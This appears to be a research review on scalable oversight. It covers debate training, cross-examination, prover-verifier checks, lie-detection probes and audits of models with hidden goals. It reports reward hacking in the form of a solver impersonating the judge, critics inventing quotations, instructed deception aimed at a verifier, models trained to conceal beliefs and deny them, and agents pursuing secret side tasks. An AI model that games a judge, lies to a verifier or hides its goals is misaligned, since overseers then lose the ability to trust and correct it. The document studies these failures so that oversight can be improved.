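Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and noted that the program fails when *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The judge derived the minimum again, found it was 5 for three vertices, and rejected the program.

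In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0. The program had no special rule for this case and printed 4. The judge made a table of checks that included a nonexistent special rule and confidently dismissed the objection. Asking the critic for more detail would not have helped unless the judge had also read the code.

The evidence for the condition comes from five pairs of models. Both its parts held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data do not show whether either part alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both parts on a small set of labelled problems before using debate in a new area.

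### What happens when the debaters train

All the results so far come from models that were instructed to debate but not trained on the judge's verdicts. In the original proposal, debate is mainly a way to train models, because the judge's verdicts are supposed to reward honest answers.

Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate against itself on QuALITY questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after training, though no one told the debaters which answers were right. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The researchers had first trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities, which answers the objection that a credulous judge makes consultancy look worse than it is.

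In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A smaller model voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The critic had a larger effect on the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

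The experiments also tested a rebuttal, in which the solver could answer the critic before the judge voted. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critic helped and a rebuttal helped further, making the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic alone. This is the best evidence from training that a longer exchange between debaters can help.

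In the rebuttals, the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics.

Exploiting a judge in this way is called judge hacking, and both the solver and the critic can do it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The Google DeepMind researchers expect judge hacking unless a protocol restricts the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

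The researchers also used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, but the critic improved slowly. When they asked a critic to classify solutions instead, it learned to do so accurately. A critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and still have trouble convincing the judge, which fits the second part of the condition Elasky and colleagues describe.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled many answers from the debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and favoured those that the judge rated highest. The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of 50,000 rebuttals.

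On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this problem. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, though the experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit.

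### Why the measured gain is small

A longer exchange may add little on these tasks. In the programming debates, the proposer writes the whole program, and the critic reads it before naming a flaw. This is close to the single-step challenge, in which one pointer is enough. The critic's choice of flaw depends on the proposer's answer, so the debate is adaptive even though the critic speaks only once. Removing the rebuttals removes only the later rounds, which in theory the judge does not need if the solution is complete and the critic can find the flaw.

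The halving game needs many rounds because nobody writes out the whole computation. None of these experiments used a task like that. The stories in QuALITY are about 28,000 characters long, and Michael and colleagues found that human debates revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. A skilled debater can often use the opening statement to identify the decisive passage. The results on rebuttals support this explanation, but a proper test would need tasks of varying length in which the debaters could write out only part of their reasoning.

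There is good evidence that judges often use debates badly. Michael and colleagues saw human judges overlook clear arguments, and Elasky and colleagues saw model judges ignore correct objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates. Anthropic planned for this in its 2023 protocol, which trains the judge on debates about questions with known answers. The judge and both debaters take part in a single dialogue.

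The evidence that judges ask weak *questions* is less direct. In some of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, careful questioning drew out the right evidence, so better questioners might do better. But a judge that fails to check an objection it has already received would probably gain little from requesting another. Khan and colleagues' interactive debates do not show whether the judges asked poor questions or the debaters had already covered what the judges needed to know.

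Models may also be too poor at lying for questions to make much difference. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Debate did no better than consultancy with GPT-4, probably because judges could detect its lies without an opponent's help. The humans also quoted the story more than twice as much per round as GPT-4 did, so skill at lying was not the only difference.

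Khan and colleagues similarly found that when they made their models more persuasive, judges became less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters. An opponent therefore seems to help the judge more when the liar is more skilled. It is unknown whether the judge's questions also help more against a skilled liar, since GPT-4-Turbo's training may have made it reluctant to lie in the interactive debates as well. Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models, which had been trained to be honest.

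Finally, a judge's accuracy at one moment differs from the incentive it creates over thousands of training steps. A critic that changes few verdicts at first may still stop a solver from later learning to impersonate the judge. Google DeepMind's results support this explanation for the critic, whose main benefit appeared only as training went on. The support for rebuttals is limited to the weakened judge and two of Arcadia's three kinds of task. Neither experiment provides such evidence for the judge's questions, because the judge asked none.

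Elasky and colleagues express the same reservation about their own result, since rebuttals that leave a verdict unchanged could still give a model useful practice. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also doubt that findings from debate experiments carry over to other oversight protocols. Questions have added little to debates, where an opponent has often raised the important objection before the judge can ask, but they may add more when an overseer questions a single model.

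## Experiments in which one model is questioned

People who doubt a chatbot's answer usually have no second model to argue against it, so they ask the chatbot more questions. Researchers have studied this with questions based on the model's replies and with questions written beforehand. Both methods can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but there is very little evidence on which works better when the number of questions is the same.

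### An examiner that writes its own follow-ups

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one language model examine a claim made by another. They call this cross-examination, but it involves no saved copies, and the model under examination sees the conversation so far. It works in three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim, for example that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, and writes a first set of questions. The other model answers them one at a time.
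2. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether it has follow-up questions. This repeats until it has none left or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In the example, the model answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus. The examiner asked for more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the claim about Hera. The examiner had no reference documents, so it had to rely on contradictions and its own knowledge.

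The researchers tested the method on four sets of factual questions. On the trivia questions, asking GPT-3 whether it was sure exposed only 20% of its false claims. Three examinations with a majority vote exposed 72%, and 83% of the claims they rejected were indeed false. The F1 score combines these two percentages into one number, which is 100 for a perfect examiner. With GPT-3 in both roles, the F1 scores were:

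| Question set | One examination | Majority of three examinations | No follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts to complete) | 74.1 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.1 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions (real user queries) | 68.5 | 78.0 | 68.3 |
| PopQA (facts about named people and things) | 72.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

Cohen and colleagues compare the last column with the majority vote and conclude that follow-up questions matter a great deal. But the three examinations differ because the examiner samples new follow-ups each time, so removing the follow-ups probably removes the benefit of voting too. When the comparison is with a single examination instead, the follow-ups added 0.2 to 3.9 points. When ChatGPT examined the smaller model LLaMA, they added 0.6 to 1.7 points.

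Even these small gains may not come from adapting the questions. The examiner writes its first questions before seeing any answers, so an examination without follow-ups is much like a fixed list, but it is also shorter. A fair test would have replaced the follow-ups with the same number of extra questions written at the start.

The researchers also read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had given at least one wrong answer during questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that some models hold false beliefs that are consistent with each other, so the examiner has no contradiction to find. Separate copies of the model would not help in such cases, because they would share the same beliefs.

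In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to write better follow-up questions by starting from the model's explanation of its answer. Their program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, looks for statements that connect, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and records the answer a consistent model would give to each.

In one example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explains that the first guest is giving items and the second is giving information, and then chooses the second. The program then asks whether donating items implies giving items. If the model answers no, it contradicts its own explanation.

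Human raters gave full marks to 45.0% of the program's questions, compared with 38.3% for a language model working alone. These percentages come from only 40 and 60 questions respectively, so the difference could easily be chance. The program failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time, compared with 7% for the language model alone, but software can detect and discard these failures. When the program wrote three questions about the same explanation instead of one, the share with full marks fell on average from 37.5% to 21.7%. The raters judged only the questions, so the study does not show how many wrong answers the questions would expose.

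### Answers that survive a challenge

In May 2026, *Trust but Verify* introduced prover-verifier deliberation, which uses questioning to decide which answers to trust. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that someone could check separately. The verifier, usually a smaller model, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the claim that looks weakest. The prover then defends that claim and may change its answer. If the verifier hasn't reached a verdict after twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

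The system reports only answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed. It sets the rest aside for a person or a stronger model.

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, was the verifier. Zhang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Haiku accepted 108 answers without revision, and 93.5% of them were right. Of the other 90 answers, 51.1% were right.

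The May paper gives 84.2% and 52.2% for the same pair, with a larger share of answers accepted. Zhang and colleagues took their figures from the same project's records, and it is unclear why the two sets of figures differ.

These percentages show that the verifier's verdict is informative, but not that the questions made it so, since Haiku could accept an answer without asking anything. In the May experiments, requiring at least one challenge raised the accuracy of accepted answers from 84.2% to 89.9% and lowered the share accepted from 77% to 65%. The requirement may have made Haiku stricter as well as better informed.

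A simpler method, without questioning, had Sonnet answer each question eight times independently and kept an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. It kept 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. That is better than either version of deliberation in the May paper, but it takes eight model calls per question, compared with three to six for deliberation.

The two methods also catch different errors. All eight attempts agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and deliberation had set aside 8 of them. It had also set aside 27 of the 130 right answers on which all eight attempts agreed. Answers that both methods approved were right 96.3% of the time.

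A second model may not be essential either. When Sonnet played both roles in a single reply, 83.9% of the answers it accepted were right, about the same as with Haiku as verifier. But 70.3% of the answers it didn't accept were also right, so its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly than Haiku's did.

The verifier's ability matters more on harder questions. The table shows how often each verifier accepted the prover's first answer unrevised when that answer was right and when it was wrong. The researchers used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

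| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
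| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenges answers it partly recognizes and accepts those it cannot evaluate. On the same questions, a stronger pair was much better at recognizing right answers but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

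In these runs the prover defended the answer it thought best. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which did not know about this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In a second version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), an increase that could be due to chance.

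Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's sincere mistakes (15%) than of its deliberate lies, though there were only 47 sincere mistakes. One likely reason is that Sonnet makes sincere mistakes mostly on hard questions, where Haiku struggles too, while the lies covered all 198 questions. The lies came from two sets of instructions, and a model trained to get past the verifier might do much better, so lies could succeed more often than the 9.1% measured here.

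The simulations left out the random checks and the evidence threshold that the theory requires, so its bounds do not apply to them. They also had no verifier that issued the same challenges whatever the prover said, so they cannot show the effect of choosing the weakest claim to challenge.

### Fixed questions and lie detectors

A fixed list of questions doesn't require a skilled examiner, and a model can answer all the questions at once. Researchers have mostly used such lists to detect lies by looking for patterns in the answers, so even a false answer can be informative.

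Pacchiardi and colleagues developed an early method of this kind in 2023. After a suspected lie, they asked the model about 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, then trained a simple classifier on the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" for each question. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the method reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. This means the classifier rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer 76% of the time.

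Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model roughly 50 questions, mostly about its original answer, such as whether the model could explain it. They asked each question separately after that answer, so no reply could depend on another follow-up question. A classifier trained on the replies predicted with an AUROC of 0.73 whether GPT-4o-mini had solved a school mathematics problem. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

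The classifier could also tell whether someone had secretly instructed GPT-4o-mini to answer wrongly. It was right 93% of the time on yes-or-no reading questions and 100% of the time when the instruction was to hide bugs in code. However, it had learned from labelled examples of honest and sabotaged answers, which an overseer facing a new kind of deception would not have.

Cooney and colleagues reduced the list to one question. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked them which country a famous city is in. They then asked each model whether it had lied. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it answers yes or no, so it can detect a lie even when the model denies it. Of the several wordings they tried, "did you lie?" worked best.

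On 31 models that followed instructions to lie, every detector tested was more accurate on more capable models. The harder test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One, for example, assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, but if the user asks, it denies having any idea of their gender.

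The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, and guessing gives 0.50. The instructed lies come from the same underlying models.

| Detector | Question asked after the answer | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from earlier work | None | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-question classifier | 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
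| "Did you lie?" probe | One direct question | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The direct question was not the best against instructed lies, but it kept the most signal against trained ones. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the same probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused the drop. The unrelated questions did little better than guessing even then.

Another language model, which read the hidden reasoning, scored 0.82, better than all three. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief, which made that model's task easier. They did not train any model to evade a detector, and they call doing so an important next step. A fixed question may be especially easy for a model to prepare for.

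A question can also help a detector without the model answering it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (July 2026) added a scripted exchange to each conversation before a probe read it, in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. The exchange made almost no difference when the probe was trained on the same kind of conversations it was judging. When the training and test datasets differed, it helped probes on Llama models, in one case by a lot, but made probes on Qwen models somewhat worse.

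*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., October 2026) introduced a much larger training set for such probes, containing 163,016 conversations. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added follow-up questions. Most of these questions come from a large fixed set, and another language model wrote some of them. Probes trained on this mixture learn to recognize lies after many different questions. The study did not compare fixed questions with questions adapted to the conversation.

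To monitor AI agents, the researchers returned to fixed questions. After every action, they asked one yes-or-no question, filled in "yes" and then "no" as the agent's answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The agent cannot deny anything because it does not choose the answer.

On SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a second task, the question was whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best language model that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7%. In another environment with long episodes, that question raised too many false alarms, so the researchers asked about a hidden side task instead. They already knew that some agents had one. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for might need several questions to find the right one, and follow-ups might help.

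Probes trained on this set also detected hidden goals in the setting where the earlier probes had failed. Two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The question therefore matters less than how the detector is trained. All these probes need access to the model's internal activity, which developers have but ordinary users do not.

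### A direct comparison, with people answering

The cleanest direct comparison of adaptive and fixed follow-ups comes from interviews with people. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict a person's choices after an interview. Another language model asked each participant ten opening questions, then three to five follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent or characteristic in the answers. The participant then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict and no answer is correct.

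Twenty-six of the 46 participants also answered four fixed follow-ups, the same for everyone. GPT-5 predicted each person's choices from the opening answers plus the adaptive follow-ups, and again from the opening answers plus the fixed ones. Its accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.028 to +0.042, which rules out a large advantage for either kind but not a small one.

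The conditions were close to equal, but the fixed questions and answers were somewhat shorter, with a median of 368 tokens (words or parts of words) against 532. Participants also answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, so the choices they had just made may have influenced their answers.

The full interviews barely helped GPT-5 predict these choices. Across all 46 participants, its accuracy was 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants reached 0.407. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an audit found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. If neither kind of follow-up draws out the relevant information, comparing them provides little evidence about cases where that information is available.

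The interviews did help with a different task, raising GPT-5's success at naming a participant's personality type within two guesses from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues link the gain to the adaptive follow-ups. They also cite a study with separate groups that found no difference between adaptive interviews and fixed questionnaires, and another in which adaptive questions did better only when the questioner could ask very few.

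These participants had no reason to mislead the interviewer, and there was no fact that a good question could have exposed. An AI model under suspicion differs in both respects. When an overseer checks a timetable, the model may try to hide a conflict, but each reply can also point to a record that proves the conflict exists.

### What a fair test would need

A limited search found no experiment in which an adaptive questioner and one with a fixed list of questions examined the same AI model with the same number of questions. Automated audits seem the most likely place to find one. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, and some of the models are trained not to confess. It also includes an AI investigator that chooses its own questions and tools. The researchers compared sets of tools for this investigator, but the published summary describes no investigator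 that worked through a fixed list.

In the study, tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigator. The most effective tools used other models to write widely varied prompts for the model under audit. Variety may therefore be part of why an investigator succeeds, and a long fixed list of questions could provide that too. An audit comparing an investigator with a fixed list would need to make the list's questions equally varied.

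The model's training can matter as much as the questions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes interrogations in which an ordinary model with a secret objective almost always denied having one. A model trained to report such objectives often admitted to having one but still refused to give details. A comparison of questioners would need both kinds of model, because even a good question may get no information from a model that denies everything.

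Zhang and colleagues proposed a study with three groups of human reviewers. One group would check a whole claim at once, another would make small checks from an indexed file, and the third would make the same small checks by asking the model for evidence. The researchers would randomly assign people to the groups within each level of expertise.

The experiment would mainly measure how many false claims each group accepts and how many true claims it rejects as the number of rounds grows. The researchers would also record every question, the evidence the model supplied, each check and the reason for stopping. If reviewers rejected more true claims in longer reviews, these records would show whether the model had failed to supply usable evidence or the reviewer had misread it.

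This design does not isolate the effect of follow-up questions, because someone with an indexed file can also choose each check after seeing the result of the last one. A fourth group, whose checks come from a random list drawn up beforehand, would provide a non-adaptive comparison. The study would also have to be large. If follow-ups reduced the share of false claims accepted from 15% to 10%, each group would need to review nearly 700 false claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
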